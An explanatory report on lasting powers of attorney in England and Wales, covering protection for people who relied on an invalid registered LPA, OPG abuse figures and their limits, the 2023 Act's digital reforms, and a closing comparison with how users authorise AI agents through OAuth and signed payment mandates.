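This leaves out the donors who made their LPAs longest ago, who are presumably more likely than recent donors to be relying on them now. Those who still have capacity can make a new LPA for £92. For the others, the attorneys have to show the original, an office copy (supplied by the OPG from its own records) or a certified copy. A solicitor, a notary, a stockbroker or a donor who still has capacity can certify a copy by signing a statement on every page. A bank that doubts whether an old LPA is still in force can ask for a search of the register, which shows the LPA's current status.

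### If a registered LPA turns out to be invalid

After *TA*, an LPA may be invalid even if the register shows no defect. Section 14 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects people who relied on the registration.

If the OPG registered a document that never created an LPA, anyone who dealt with the attorney can rely on the transaction as if the LPA had been real, unless they knew that there was no LPA or knew of something that would have ended the attorney's authority anyway. Attorneys have similar protection, as the brothers did in *RI*, but they can still be liable for other wrongs, such as keeping the donor's money.

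Later buyers of property need something extra. Suppose Mark sells Maureen's flat to Priya, who sells it to Tom, and a court then finds that Maureen's LPA was never valid. Tom's ownership depends on what Priya knew when she dealt with Mark, and he can't easily find that out. The Act conclusively presumes in Tom's favour that Mark's sale to Priya was valid if either:

- the sale to Priya was completed within 12 months of the LPA's registration; or
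- Priya makes a statutory declaration (a formal statement that it is a crime to falsify) that she had no reason to doubt Mark's authority to sell. She must do so before Tom's purchase is completed or within three months afterwards.

Section 14's protection is generous because it depends on what the other person knew, not on what a careful person would have found out. A bank that relied on an old certified copy without checking the register could still be protected, even if the OPG had already cancelled the registration. But section 14 covers only documents that the OPG registered, so a bank can't rely on it after paying out on a forged LPA with a fake stamp. That gives banks a reason to ask for an access code or a search.

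Without these rules, every bank and house buyer might want to question the certificate provider again before dealing with an attorney, which would make LPAs much less useful. But the rules put donors at risk of loss. If Mark sold Maureen's flat too cheaply under an invalid LPA, she couldn't get it back from an innocent buyer. She, or more likely a deputy acting for her, would have to claim the loss from Mark, who might have a defence or no money left.

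## How well does the regime protect donors?

Nobody knows how often donors lose money to dishonest attorneys, and those who do may never get it back. The best available evidence is the OPG's count of the concerns people report to it, which can only include abuse that somebody noticed. It is also very weak evidence of whether certificates work.

### The OPG's figures

In 2025 to 2026 people raised 13,183 concerns with the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) about attorneys and deputies, 17% more than the year before. Staff accepted 3,645 for investigation and directed the remaining 9,538 to other services. They closed 2,982 investigations during the year, including some that had started earlier. According to the OPG, 13% of these led to action in the Court of Protection. Another 5% led to a milder measure, such as asking an attorney for revised accounts in a few months' time, and 82% needed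 no further action.

| 2025 to 2026 | Number | Per 10,000 registered powers |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised | 13,183 | 12.4 |
| Concerns accepted for investigation | 3,645 | 3.4 |
| Investigations closed | 2,982 | 2.8 |
| Closed investigations that led to court action | about 388 | 0.4 |

The rates are based on the register's total of about 10.6 million powers at the end of March 2026. There was about one concern for every 800 powers, and about one court action for every 27,000. The rate of concerns was almost as high the year before, at 12.1 per 10,000, so most of the 17% increase in concerns reflects the growth of the register.

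Investigations took 198 working days on average, or about nine months, against a target of 70 and an average of 93 two years earlier. By the end of March the OPG had 3,224 investigations open, more than it had closed all year. If a case then goes to court, it takes another 72 working days on average when the attorney agrees to the outcome early on, and 161 otherwise. A contested case can therefore last well over a year from the first report to the final order. The OPG assesses the immediate risk within two working days for 97% of concerns, and the court can suspend an attorney during the investigation, but an attorney can empty a bank account within hours, before either safeguard takes effect.

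### Why 24% became 11%

On 28 October 2025 the minister Sarah Sackman told MPs that abuse of LPAs was "thankfully relatively rare". Parallel Parliament's *Lasting Power of Attorney Debate* (2025) gives the 2024 to 2025 figures she relied on. The OPG had 9.3 million powers on its register and received about 11,300 concerns. About 3,800 of those led to a full investigation, and 24% of completed investigations led to court action.

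The 24% figure was an error in the Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025), which Sackman had quoted correctly. The OPG corrected the figure to 11% in July 2026.

The original report counted 3,465 closed investigations. The OPG later found that this total included cases its investigators had finished with in earlier years, which had since gone to court or to other agencies. Removing these 506 cases left 2,959. The share counted as leading to court action fell from 24% to 11%, or from about 832 cases to about 325. That is a fall of 507, so nearly all the removed cases must have been counted as leading to court action. The number that needed no further action hardly changed.

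A careful reader could have spotted the problem in the original report, which also records that the OPG filed 509 supervision and investigation applications in court that year, far fewer than 832. Oddly, the OPG dates the data check behind the correction to March 2025, four months before it published the wrong figure.

The correction means that about one in nine completed investigations led to court, rather than the one in four MPs had heard. It doesn't mean that more attorneys escaped action, because the OPG had put real cases in the wrong year.

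### Is abuse rare?

Sackman's conclusion doesn't follow from her figures, even with the percentage corrected. She compared the number of concerns with the number of registered powers, and neither is a good measure of what she wanted to know.

A concern can be raised only if someone notices the abuse. In *Researching the financial abuse of individuals lacking mental capacity*, Dalley, Gilhooly and colleagues (2017) point out that this abuse often happens at home and within the family, and leaves no visible injury. Victims may not know about it or be able to report it. A paper from the Society of Conservative Lawyers describes a man of 78 who appointed his son as his attorney. Over six years the son stole almost £500,000 and left his father with 50p. The theft came to light only when the care home evicted the father, who by then owed more than £85,000 in fees.

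The register greatly overstates how many donors are at risk, because it counts documents rather than donors and many of the powers are not in use. It held about 2.5 million powers in 2017, so at least three quarters of today's total are less than ten years old, and most people who apply are planning ahead. The OPG publishes no figure for how many attorneys are acting. If one in ten powers were in use, and all the concerns were about those, the rate would be 124 concerns per 10,000 powers in use, or more than 1% a year. An attorney may act for many years, so the risk over the life of a power would be higher than the annual rate.

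Other problems with the figures could make them overstate abuse by attorneys. Some of the concerns are about deputies, who managed the affairs of about 64,500 people at the end of the year. Two feuding sisters may each report the other. A concern also isn't proof of abuse. The OPG found that 82% of investigations needed no further action, but that category includes cases it resolved as well as those where it found no evidence. In an example from its 2024 to 2025 report, an attorney had made transactions that didn't seem to be in the donor's best interests, but returned the money when the OPG got in touch, and the case closed with no further action.

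The trend is also hard to interpret. In 2016 to 2017 the OPG investigated 1,266 cases, about 5.1 for every 10,000 registered powers, compared with 3.4 accepted for investigation now. Attorneys may be behaving better, but the register has also filled up with powers that nobody is using yet and the OPG has become more selective, either of which would lower the rate.

So Sackman may well be right that abuse is rare among all registered powers. Her figures don't show that it is rare once an attorney has taken over the donor's money, which is what a donor would want to know.

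### What researchers have found

Surveys haven't settled the question either. In 2004 researchers interviewed 2,111 people in the UK aged 66 and over, and 0.7% reported financial abuse. But the survey covered only private households and left out people who lacked the capacity to take part, so it missed many of the people most at risk. Dalley and colleagues also cite figures of 1.3% from Ireland and 5.2% from the United States. All three figures cover financial abuse of older people whether or not the abuser held a power of attorney.

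*Exploring Financial Abuse as a Feature of Family Life* (Dalley, Gilhooly and colleagues) analysed 34 Court of Protection cases from 2015, mostly about attorneys, and found financial misbehaviour in 18. Attorneys had failed to keep accounts, mixed the donor's money with their own, or made large gifts to themselves. One man charged his mother £400 a day for visiting her and told the court that her estate needed no protection because he was her sole heir.

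The sample can't show how common such behaviour is, because these disputes were serious enough to reach a judge, and one judge, Denzil Lush, heard 32 of them. It is more useful for identifying warning signs. In ten of the cases the donor's care home fees were in arrears, and eight of those seemed to involve abuse.

This makes one of the OPG's recent changes look risky. When care home fees go unpaid, it now asks the attorneys to resolve the problem before it considers a full investigation. That saves time, and the explanation is often innocent. In one case, the attorneys had felt overwhelmed by the decision whether to sell the donor's house. But the change may also warn a dishonest attorney, and it will reduce the number of investigations even if attorneys behave no better.

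Abusers seldom face anything worse than removal. In one London borough, the police took action in only 5% of concluded cases of suspected financial abuse (Dalley, Gilhooly and colleagues, 2017, *Financial Abuse of People Lacking Mental Capacity*).

### Badly made or badly used

None of the types of misconduct the researchers list from the 34 cases concerns how the donor came to sign. The OPG's investigations likewise focus on how attorneys and deputies use their powers, because that is its statutory role. Its figures are therefore poor evidence of how well certificates work.

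A donor can make an LPA properly and still lose everything. Maureen, in the earlier example, might answer all of Ian's questions adequately, and Mark might start stealing from her ten years later when his business fails. Ian would still have been right to sign the certificate. A certificate provider can do no more about later theft than prompt the donor to think harder about whom to appoint.

In *RI*, by contrast, the OPG found no misconduct by the attorneys, but the donor had never had the capacity to appoint them. Probably nobody would have questioned the donor's capacity if the brothers had paid for the holiday in Blackpool.

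Bad certificates tend to come to light by accident. A son's visit to a solicitor exposed the ones in *TA*, and, as Rose reported, a county court judge's concerns exposed Cornford's. There may be many more on LPAs that no one has had reason to question, and most of those LPAs are probably doing no harm.

### Denzil Lush's warning

The best-known critic of LPAs is Lush, who retired as senior judge of the Court of Protection in 2016. In 2017 he said he would never sign one. The Law Gazette reported that he had by then adjudicated in 6,000 power of attorney cases. He blamed a lack of transparency for suspicions within families that grow until they "explode". He didn't elaborate, but donors don't have to tell their relatives about an LPA and attorneys don't have to file accounts. He also disliked the government's promotion of LPAs, calling it a "crusade" that had "demonised" deputyship, as Godfrey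 reported in *Former judge warns of 'lack of safeguards' in power of attorney*.

Lush thought abuse occurred in about one case in eight. At that rate, 1.3 million powers on the present register would involve abuse. The Transparency Project made the same calculation in 2017, when the register was much smaller, and got about 300,000, more than 200 times the number of cases the OPG investigated that year.

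His estimate is weak evidence. He first made it in 1998, when only EPAs existed and no one had to certify anything, though he said in 2017 that nothing since had changed his mind. He also admitted there was no real research. He has seen 6,000 cases and knows a great deal about how attorneys steal, but he meets only the families who end up in court. The Transparency Project's comparison isn't quite fair to him, because he was presumably talking about abuse at any time while a power is in use, and the OPG's figure covers only one year's investigations.

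### Fabian Hamilton's Bill

The main critic in Parliament has been Fabian Hamilton, a Labour MP who introduced a Powers of Attorney Bill in November 2024. In introducing it, he told a story that bears directly on certificates. A woman had taken a constituent's father to a registry office to marry him, but the registrar refused because the man couldn't give his own address. A week later, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *MPs hear call to end 'alarming' abuse of elderly*, a solicitor signed the document that gave her an LPA over his money and care.

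This is one side's account. Capacity is assessed separately for each decision, so the registrar and the solicitor could in theory both have been right. But it is hard to imagine the man explaining what an attorney could do with his house. If the story is accurate, an official with no special training in LPAs protected him better than a solicitor did.

Hamilton returned to the subject in the October 2025 debate, where he said that he had received hundreds of testimonies. Parallel Parliament (2025) records several of his examples:

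- One person had become attorney under tens of LPAs and had taken several donors' money before a bank noticed.
- A man named Azhar Hayat lost £126,000, most of which went into a company whose sole director was his attorney. The OPG took more than four months to end the LPA, and he recovered nothing.
- A trading standards officer suspected a certificate provider of selling LPAs for far more than the usual fee, but couldn't get the information needed to prosecute.

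Hamilton accepts that the vast majority of attorneys behave well and that cases of abuse may amount to only a fraction of 1%, but he argues that a small share of millions is still a lot of people. He and Sackman disagree less about how often abuse happens than the tone of the debate suggests.

Some of his other claims need care. He said that the OPG disregards about 65% of potential financial abuse because the donor has capacity. In 2024 to 2025 the OPG directed 66% of all concerns elsewhere, but it can do so for other reasons, such as the donor's death, so his figure may cover all of them. He also said that the OPG has no power to access attorneys' financial records. Sackman replied that it can request information from banks. This is weaker than a power to compel them, but in one case from 2025 to 2026 the OPG did get evidence from financial institutions after the attorneys had failed to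 provide accounts.

Having mental capacity doesn't protect a donor from coercion. *Lasting power of attorney*, an article in the British Journal of Nursing, discusses a 2024 case in which a woman had capacity to decide about contact with her daughter, who was also her attorney, but the daughter was coercing her. The court could still step in, and it ordered that the two have only supervised contact, but someone had to bring the case first.

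UK Parliament's *Powers of Attorney Bill* (2025) sets out Hamilton's proposed changes. It would place duties on banks and care homes, deal with the OPG's powers to investigate, and require attorneys to tell the OPG when a donor dies. Its long title doesn't mention certificate providers. That may be sensible, since most of his examples are about attorneys who misused a power, but the Bill would not address the solicitor in his opening story. It had not reached second reading by the time of the debate and has not become law.

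Others share his concern. *Financial Abuse* (Boyce-Mann, 2026), a guide for practitioners, cites a 2024 report by STEP, a professional body for inheritance advisers, and the Alzheimer's Society, which concluded that financial abuse is increasing. *Advisers urged to remain 'alert' as LPA financial misconduct complaints rise* (Professional Adviser, October 2026) reported that complaints of financial misconduct under LPAs had reached a record of almost 12,000. However, the register is growing by more than a million powers a year, so a record number of complaints would be expected even if attorneys were behaving no worse than before.

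### Would a deputy be safer?

Lush suggested that many people would do better to make no LPA and let the court appoint a deputy if they lose capacity. Unlike attorneys, deputies must report to the OPG every year and buy a security bond, a kind of insurance that repays the person if the deputy misuses their money.

The usual reply is that deputies cost much more than LPAs. The Transparency Project set out the prices in 2017, when registering an LPA cost £82. A deputyship cost about £1,570 in the first year, before any hearing or legal fees: £400 for the application, typically £250 for medical evidence, a £100 first-year fee, £320 for supervision, and £500 or more for a bond on an estate of £300,000. The supervision fee was charged every year. The fees have changed since, but the gap is still wide.

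The more important objection is that the donor can't choose the deputy. Nobody can apply for one until the person has lost capacity, and then the court decides. It will often pick a relative who applies, but the donor might have chosen a different one. The process also takes time, and bills still have to be paid in the meantime. For health care, a deputy cannot fully replace an attorney, because no deputy can refuse life-sustaining treatment on someone's behalf.

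Deputies can be dishonest too. Gladys Meek's deputies, both relatives, spent her money on lavish gifts for themselves and their families. The Transparency Project cites the case against Lush, but the case partly supports him. The spending came to light because the OPG visited the deputies, and the bond was large enough to cover what the court refused to approve. If they had been attorneys, the OPG might not have visited, and there would have been no bond.

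The OPG doesn't publish separate figures for concerns about attorneys and deputies, so it is unknown whether deputies steal less often. The OPG could hardly supervise every attorney as it does deputies, since there are about 165 registered powers for every deputyship. A donor can arrange cheaper supervision, for example by instructing the attorneys to send yearly accounts to a relative or an accountant, but most donors leave the instructions page of the form blank.

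### What would show that certificates work?

There appears to be no published study of how well certificate providers do their job. O'Sullivan (2021), in *Financial abuse, statutory provisions and the courts*, reviewed the safeguards for EPAs and LPAs and concluded that there was room to add new ones and strengthen existing ones, but this does not show how often a provider stops a bad LPA.

The main difficulty in assessing the certificate is that no one records when it works. If a provider doubts the donor's understanding and declines to sign, the form is not submitted and the OPG never hears of it, so no one knows how often this happens. If providers had refused one donor for every hundred applications in 2025 to 2026, there would have been about 16,000 refusals, some 40 times the number of investigations that led to court action, and the certificate would look like the most important protection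 in the system. If they had refused one in 10,000, it would look like a formality.

Recording refusals would therefore help most. Providers could tell the OPG when they refused a certificate and why, and the OPG could check whether the same donor later registered an LPA with a certificate from another provider. Some refusals would still be mistakes, and the records would not include people whom the certificate had deterred from trying.

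A random check would measure the opposite error, certificates that people should not have signed. Soon after registration, the OPG could send visitors to 1,000 randomly chosen donors to ask them about the points in Poole's list. It would also need to question the certificate providers separately, because some donors would have understood the LPA when they signed it but forgotten it since. If 30 of the donors had never understood the document, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 4%. The OPG commissioned 10,647 visits in 2025 to 2026, so this would add less than a tenth to the work. The Transparency Project mentions a proposal that providers write down questions and answers instead of just signing a declaration, which would make the check much easier.

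Another comparison would need no new visits. Before July 2015, donors who named nobody to notify needed two certificates, and since then they have needed only one. A study could compare LPAs from these donors before the change with LPAs from similar donors since. If the second certificate stopped many bad LPAs, the court should have cancelled a larger share of the later LPAs than of the earlier ones over the same length of time on the register. The result would be rough, because the forms changed at the same time, and it would measure only what a second certificate adds to a first. But the OPG's copies of registered LPAs already contain most of the information needed.

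## What will the digital reforms change?

The government has been planning to move LPAs online since 2021, and Parliament passed an Act to allow it in 2023. As of December 2026, almost none of the Act is in force and donors still sign on paper.

### What is digital today

Donors have been able to fill in the form online since 2013, according to Which?'s *Power of attorney system to go online*. But they still have to print it, sign it in front of a witness, and get the same paper copy to the certificate provider and every attorney. If an attorney lives abroad, the donor has to post the form and wait for it to come back. Nobody can witness a signature by video call, according to the Office of the Public Guardian (2024). The donor and attorneys can share the LPA online, through "Use an LPA", only after it is registered.

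An LPA is on paper because it is a deed, which the donor must sign before a witness. An electronic version needs new rules on how people sign it and how to prove later that they did.

### The 2021 consultation

The Ministry of Justice consulted on seven proposals between July and October 2021. Users had told it that the paper process was cumbersome, and the Office of the Public Guardian was spending a lot on staff and storage for the forms. Legal Futures' *Digital LPAs to be registered in two weeks under reform plan* reported that the aim was to cut registration from 40 days to 14 in most cases. The ministry's *Impact Assessment* (2022) put the reforms' net benefit to society at £96.2 million.

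The Ministry of Justice also thought the paper safeguards were getting weaker. The OPG trusts that a witness exists and was in the room. Its staff never meet the donor, so they can't compare the donor's face with a passport photograph.

The most contested proposal concerned the witness. The Ministry offered three options: abolish the witness, allow witnessing by video, or replace the witness with some digital record showing that the donor had signed. It preferred the third. Of the 313 people and organisations that responded, between 282 and 289 answered each of the questions about these options.

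| Option | Negative | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the witness | 198 of 289 | 69% |
| Witness by video | 167 of 286 | 58% |
| Replace the witness with technology | 127 of 282 | 45% |

The 69% includes 37 near-identical responses from a campaign organised mostly by solicitors. Without them it would be 64%, so the campaign doesn't explain the result. Professionals were much more likely to oppose abolishing the witness (107 of 129) than members of the public (54 of 110). More members of the public supported replacing the witness with technology (40) than opposed it (24), although many wanted to know how it would work first.

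Many of the opponents feared more fraud and coercion. The Ministry replied that a witness confirms only that a person signed, and that protection against pressure comes from the certificate provider, even when one person does both jobs. The Court of Protection Bar Association supplied some evidence for this. Its members said that when the court was deciding whether an LPA was valid, witnesses to the LPA were rarely called to give evidence, and certificate providers were called more often.

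The Ministry seems right about the witness's legal role, though it accepted that some witnesses look out for the donor. It dropped the idea of abolishing the witness outright but kept investigating a digital replacement.

### Merging the witness and the certificate provider

Several respondents suggested that the certificate provider should also witness the donor's signature, as many professionals already do. The Ministry liked this because the provider doesn't currently have to be there when the donor signs. If the provider has to witness the signature, their conversation with the donor and the signing will normally happen together. The provider wouldn't witness the attorneys' signatures, because the Ministry wants the role to stay connected only to the donor.

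In *TA*, the merger would have put X in the same room as KA, where X could have seen who else was there, but it wouldn't have made X ask better questions. To address that, the Ministry was considering giving certificate providers example or set questions and a way to record their assessment and send it to the OPG, particularly if they had concerns.

These changes could matter more than anything else in the reforms. A set question such as "Why did you choose these attorneys?" would have exposed how little X knew, and a written answer would have helped the court in *RI*. But a relative could rehearse set questions with the donor, so the provider would still need to ask follow-up questions. The Ministry itself said that better guidance and support for certificate providers needed no change to legislation. More than four years later, the certificate page still has no space for the donor's answers.

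The merger has a small drawback. A donor who now uses a neighbour as witness and a doctor as certificate provider involves two outsiders, but in future might involve only one. The merger is probably still worthwhile, because the witness has no duty to ask anything.

The Law Society proposed something similar by video. According to Legal Futures' *Law Society attacks plan to end witnessing of LPAs*, the certificate provider would discuss the LPA with the donor on a video call, watch the donor sign, and then act as witness. The Ministry accepted that video witnessing had worked for wills during the pandemic, but thought it could make LPAs more complicated because at least two more people have to sign.

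### The Powers of Attorney Act 2023

The Act began as a private member's Bill with government support and received Royal Assent on 18 September 2023. Its main changes are in a Schedule that amends the Mental Capacity Act.

| Matter | Now | When the Schedule is in force |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The donor or the attorneys | The donor only |
| When they can apply | After everyone has signed | Once the donor has signed |
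| Who tells the people to notify | The applicant | The OPG |
| Identity | No required check | Checks set by regulations |
| Objections on legal grounds, such as pressure | To the Court of Protection | To the OPG first |
| Objections by outsiders | To the Court of Protection | To the OPG as well |
| Proof of the LPA's contents | The stamped original or a copy | For an electronic LPA, the register entry |

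**Electronic LPAs.** The Act contains little about electronic signing. The Ministry of Justice's *Powers of Attorney Bill Explanatory Notes* (2023) explain that regulations will set out how to make an LPA digitally, on paper, or by a mixture of the two. Once the OPG has registered an LPA electronically, the register entry will be sufficient proof of the LPA's contents anywhere in the United Kingdom.

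Under the reforms, the donor signs and applies, and the OPG then collects the remaining signatures. The Ministry of Justice's *Powers of Attorney Bill Delegated Powers Memorandum* describes an application arriving before the certificate provider or the attorneys have signed.

This change of order would let the OPG count refused certificates, which it can't do now. It would already have the donor's application, so it could see that a provider had dropped out and that the donor had found another. The Act doesn't require it to check for this. Friends asked to be certificate providers may also find it harder to refuse once the donor has applied and perhaps paid.

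**Notices.** Once the document appears to be properly made, the OPG will write to the donor, every attorney and every "person to notify". This removes the risk that an attorney sends the notices early or never sends them. A donor may ask the OPG not to contact someone she has named, but only in special circumstances.

Someone who objects to an LPA on legal grounds will no longer have to go to court first. The objection won't prevent registration if the OPG is satisfied that no evidence reasonably supports it. Otherwise the donor or an attorney, rather than the objector, will have to go to court and persuade it to order registration.

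This would help Helen, whom Maureen didn't name as a person to notify. She could send the OPG her evidence that Mark had bullied their mother, and Mark would have to answer it. But a resentful relative with a plausible story could also force an honest family into court.

Helen would still have to get the timing right. The OPG only has to consider an outsider's objection if it arrives after the OPG learns that the donor intends to make an LPA, which will probably be when the donor opens an online account or requests a paper form. If Helen writes a week too early, the OPG can ignore her letter, and nobody will tell her when to write again. The Ministry of Justice says the limit avoids storing objections to LPAs that people may never make, though keeping such letters for a year or two seems a modest burden.

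The Schedule also repeals the donor's right to object, which today can stop an application by the attorneys. The repeal has some logic, since only donors will be able to apply and a donor who changes her mind can cancel the LPA while she has capacity. A woman whose son made her apply would receive a notice from the OPG, which she may not get now. But she would lose the simplest way to stop an LPA, which is to object without having to give a reason.

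The government intends to keep a paper route, with safeguards equivalent to those online, for people who can't or don't want to use the online service. A donor could sign on paper while an attorney signs online. The OPG would record each request for a paper form and link the form to a named person, so donors might no longer be able to print a blank form at home.

### What is in force

According to the commencement notes in the *Powers of Attorney Act 2023*, none of the reforms in the table is in force yet. They are all in section 1 and the Schedule, which cannot take effect until the Lord Chancellor makes regulations. Section 2, which allows chartered legal executives to certify copies of a power of attorney, as solicitors already could, came into force on 18 November 2023. Section 3, which contains the rules on commencement, has applied since Royal Assent.

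Forecasts of the start date have been too optimistic. In a trade publication article on the *Powers of Attorney Act 2023*, Ridley-Hughes and Hayton of the law firm Birketts expected the rest of the Act to come into force in early 2026. In its July 2026 annual report, the Office of the Public Guardian said it was still working with the Ministry on the service's design and the legislative changes needed to begin live testing, and gave no date. There appear to have been no commencement regulations or public pilot since then.

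Part of the delay may come from a circular problem. The Ministry argues in its memorandum that nobody can finish the detailed regulations until the service has been built and tested. But a live test needs a legal basis, because an LPA that the donor signs only on a screen isn't valid today. The Act lets the Lord Chancellor bring provisions into force for limited purposes, so a live test could perhaps begin with a small group of donors.

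### What the prototype looks like

The Ministry's designers have published parts of the service. Halligan (2025), in *Electronic signature*, describes how a donor would sign, in a design still marked as experimental:

1. The donor reads a page explaining that signing is a legal step.
2. She ticks two boxes, one to sign the LPA as a deed and one to apply to register it. She has to tick both.
3. The service texts a four-digit code to the certificate provider.
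4. The provider enters the code within 30 minutes to confirm having watched the donor sign.

The code shows that someone had the provider's phone or heard the number from the provider, but not that the provider was in the room. X, who talked to KA by phone, could have read the digits out to her or to anyone sitting beside her. A provider who did that would be making a false statement. That may deter some people, but an honest friend in a hurry might think of it as a formality.

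Halligan reports that the design tested very well, and that explaining electronic signatures beforehand was key to people's confidence. The Office of the Public Guardian's *Identity and witnessing prototype* describes an earlier test in which one tester didn't realise that ticking the box was signing, and expected another page. None of the testers was sure what a certificate provider was. This confusion about the provider is more worrying, because a donor who doesn't know what the provider is for is unlikely to choose a good one.

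A government panel reviewed the service in May 2022 and found that it met 12 of 14 standards (Central Digital & Data Office, *Modernising Lasting Powers of Attorney alpha assessment*, 2022). It failed the standards on solving the whole problem for users and making sure everyone could use the service, because the team hadn't tested it with enough disabled people or people who need help online. The team's research had also focused on people already applying online, although the plan was to more than double the share who do so. An estimate that about 70% of disabled users would verify their identity online came from a survey conducted largely online.

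### Identity checks and coercion

Today, Mark could forge his mother Maureen's signature, invent a certificate provider, apply to register the LPA himself and intercept the OPG's letter to her. Identity checks would make this much harder, because he would have to pass as her and find someone to pass as the provider.

How much harder impersonation becomes depends on the identity check. The Law Society warned that it is "very easy to obtain identity information in a person's home". A live comparison between Maureen's face and her passport photograph would stop Mark, but a request for her passport number might not. The government's 2022 announcement, *Lasting power of attorney review to improve efficiency and safety*, gave as examples of evidence a driving licence, a passport and a Government Gateway account, a login for government services that a son who does his mother's tax return may know.

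Even a perfect identity check doesn't help Maureen if Mark is standing behind her at the computer, because she is who she claims to be and will pass. The donors in *RI*, *TA* and the Cornford cases would have passed for the same reason. Cornford would probably have passed too, because an identity check doesn't cover convictions.

The government says the checks are meant to reduce fraud by false representation, and it relies on the certificate provider to detect pressure. Protection against coercion therefore still depends on the quality of the certificate provider's conversation with the donor, which is why the set questions matter.

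Regulations could require identity checks on anyone named in the LPA or taking part in the application. Ridley-Hughes and Hayton expect the checks to cover donors and certificate providers but not attorneys. Leaving out attorneys would be a missed opportunity, because verifying their identities would make it easier for the OPG to spot someone who becomes attorney under tens of LPAs, as in Hamilton's example.

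Some honest donors will struggle to prove who they are, especially if they no longer drive or travel. If the requirements aren't met, the OPG can't register the LPA without a court order. The Ministry of Justice has promised in-person or paper alternatives to the digital check, and the technical documentation in its *Make and Register an LPA* includes an option to confirm identity at a Post Office.

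An online account also creates a new opportunity for abuse. Ridley-Hughes and Hayton worry that an attorney could control an account the donor can't monitor. If Mark sets up Maureen's account with his own email address and phone number, he may receive the OPG's notices meant for her. A letter to her home can also go missing, but Helen or a carer might see it on the table.

### Less time for second thoughts

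The paper process is slow, which gives donors time to reconsider. A mother who signs on Sunday because her son is pressing her might decide on Monday not to send the form. With the prototype, she would have signed and applied to register the LPA in the same session.

In the consultation, 188 of 279 respondents said they wouldn't delay registration and 79 said they would. Most who gave reasons for delaying said they might want to change the LPA. The campaign supplied 35 of the 79, and without its responses only 18% would have wanted to delay.

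The Ministry preferred immediate registration because the OPG could find mistakes while the donor could still correct them, and gather evidence about an objection while memories were fresh. It compared an LPA to an insurance policy, which people buy hoping never to need. But it called the argument about the donor's choice and control compelling, and left the question open in 2022. The prototype's two compulsory boxes suggest that immediate registration has since been chosen.

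For most donors this is probably the right choice, because forgotten and defective forms are a known problem. The law will also still provide for a waiting period before registration, and Today's Wills and Probate reports that the parties will have two years to finish signing. But a donor under pressure will find it easier to leave a form in a drawer than to cancel an LPA, because her son may find out about the cancellation. A short cooling-off period, during which she could withdraw privately and get a refund, would restore some of the protection that the paper process gives her by accident.

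### Donors who lose capacity before applying

At present, an attorney can apply to register an LPA after the donor has lost capacity. Under the 2023 Act, only the donor will be able to apply. Suppose Maureen and everyone else who needs to sign a paper LPA have done so, but she has a severe stroke before applying to register it. Mark couldn't apply for her, and the family might need a deputy even though she had done almost everything the law required.

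For donors who sign online, the prototype largely solves this by combining the signature with the application. The paper process could do the same if the donor's signature also counted as the application and someone else could post the form. The regulations will have to settle whether to allow this.

People who have already signed a paper LPA but not registered it may face a greater risk. Nobody knows how many such forms there are, since the OPG learns of an LPA only when someone applies to register it. If the new rule applied to these forms without exception, any whose donor had already lost capacity would become useless the day the rule took effect. The Act allows the Lord Chancellor to make transitional provisions, which could let attorneys keep applying to register LPAs signed under the old rules. Until the regulations appear, a donor with a signed form can avoid the risk by registering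 it.

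## How could a certificate of understanding work for grants of authority to AI?

People can already let an AI agent spend their money or change their records without a witness, a certificate or an entry on a register. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reports that in March 2026 most consumer agents still had narrow tasks and left important steps for the user to confirm. The CMA expected people to move gradually from using tools to handing over whole outcomes, such as managing their household bills.

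### How people and firms authorise AI agents

Many online services handle permissions through OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets one program use a person's account with another service. A user who wants an agent to read her calendar logs in, sees a list of the permissions the agent has requested, and clicks to allow them. The agent then receives a token, a digital pass that can keep working when she is offline.

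*AI Identity* (2026), a review of technical standards, explains why OAuth suits agents badly. OAuth assumes that a person is there to consent and that the permission goes no further than one program, but an agent may act days later and pass part of the job to another agent. Unless developers adapt OAuth, the agent gets either the user's own token or a key that gives it more access than it needs. Both make it hard to work out afterwards who did what.

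An agent can also stop and ask for approval before a risky step, so users don't have to foresee every situation. But South, Marro and colleagues (2025) warn in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* of "prompt fatigue", in which people grant requests without reading them properly.

An administrator at a firm can decide which files, databases and tools an AI agent may use, and the employee who works with the agent may never see those settings. South and colleagues prefer such fixed limits to instructions in ordinary language, because conventional software can enforce them even if somebody tricks the agent.

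Payment companies are also developing signed mandates, which limit what an agent may buy and how it may pay. Google has contributed its version, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes login standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that is turning it into common specifications.

### A payment mandate step by step

Suppose a woman wants an agent to buy a washing machine when it finds a good one for under £500. She doesn't want to be asked again. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase works like this:

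1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. One limits what it may buy and the other limits the payment. As Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains, open mandates record the user's goals and limits before there is a particular basket.
2. A "trusted surface", which might be a screen in her banking app, shows her the limits. It must run on conventional software, not a language model, and must get her informed consent before she signs.
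3. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows.
4. The agent finds a machine for £460, and the shop sends it a signed description of the basket.
5. The agent uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that exact basket.
6. The shop checks the basket against her limits. The company that holds her payment details checks the payment in the same way.
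7. The shop and its payment processor return receipts, which either side can use as evidence in a dispute.

South and colleagues propose something similar for tasks other than shopping. Their scheme uses one token to identify the user and another to identify the agent. The user then signs a delegation token, which links the two and can state what the agent may do and when its authority ends. A bank could check all of this before acting on the agent's instructions. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, adds a rule that an agent delegating to another agent cannot pass on more authority than it has.

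### What the signature doesn't prove

These schemes can provide good evidence of who authorised which agent, to do what, and for how long, but much less evidence of whether the user understood what they were authorising. AP2 requires informed consent but sets no test of understanding, and in a dispute its records show what the user saw. A signature can't ensure that the user "knowingly granted" the authority, as South and colleagues want it to, because a user may sign a list of permissions without reading it, just as a donor may sign an LPA unread.

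The risk is greater if an AI system writes the list. In one version of South and colleagues' scheme, the user describes the limits in ordinary language, a language model turns them into formal rules, and the user reviews the result. South and colleagues accept that users may miss subtle errors, and that longer rules are harder to check. The user could misunderstand what the rules allow, just as Frank Dobbs, the fictional donor, was wrong about who would control the sale of his house.

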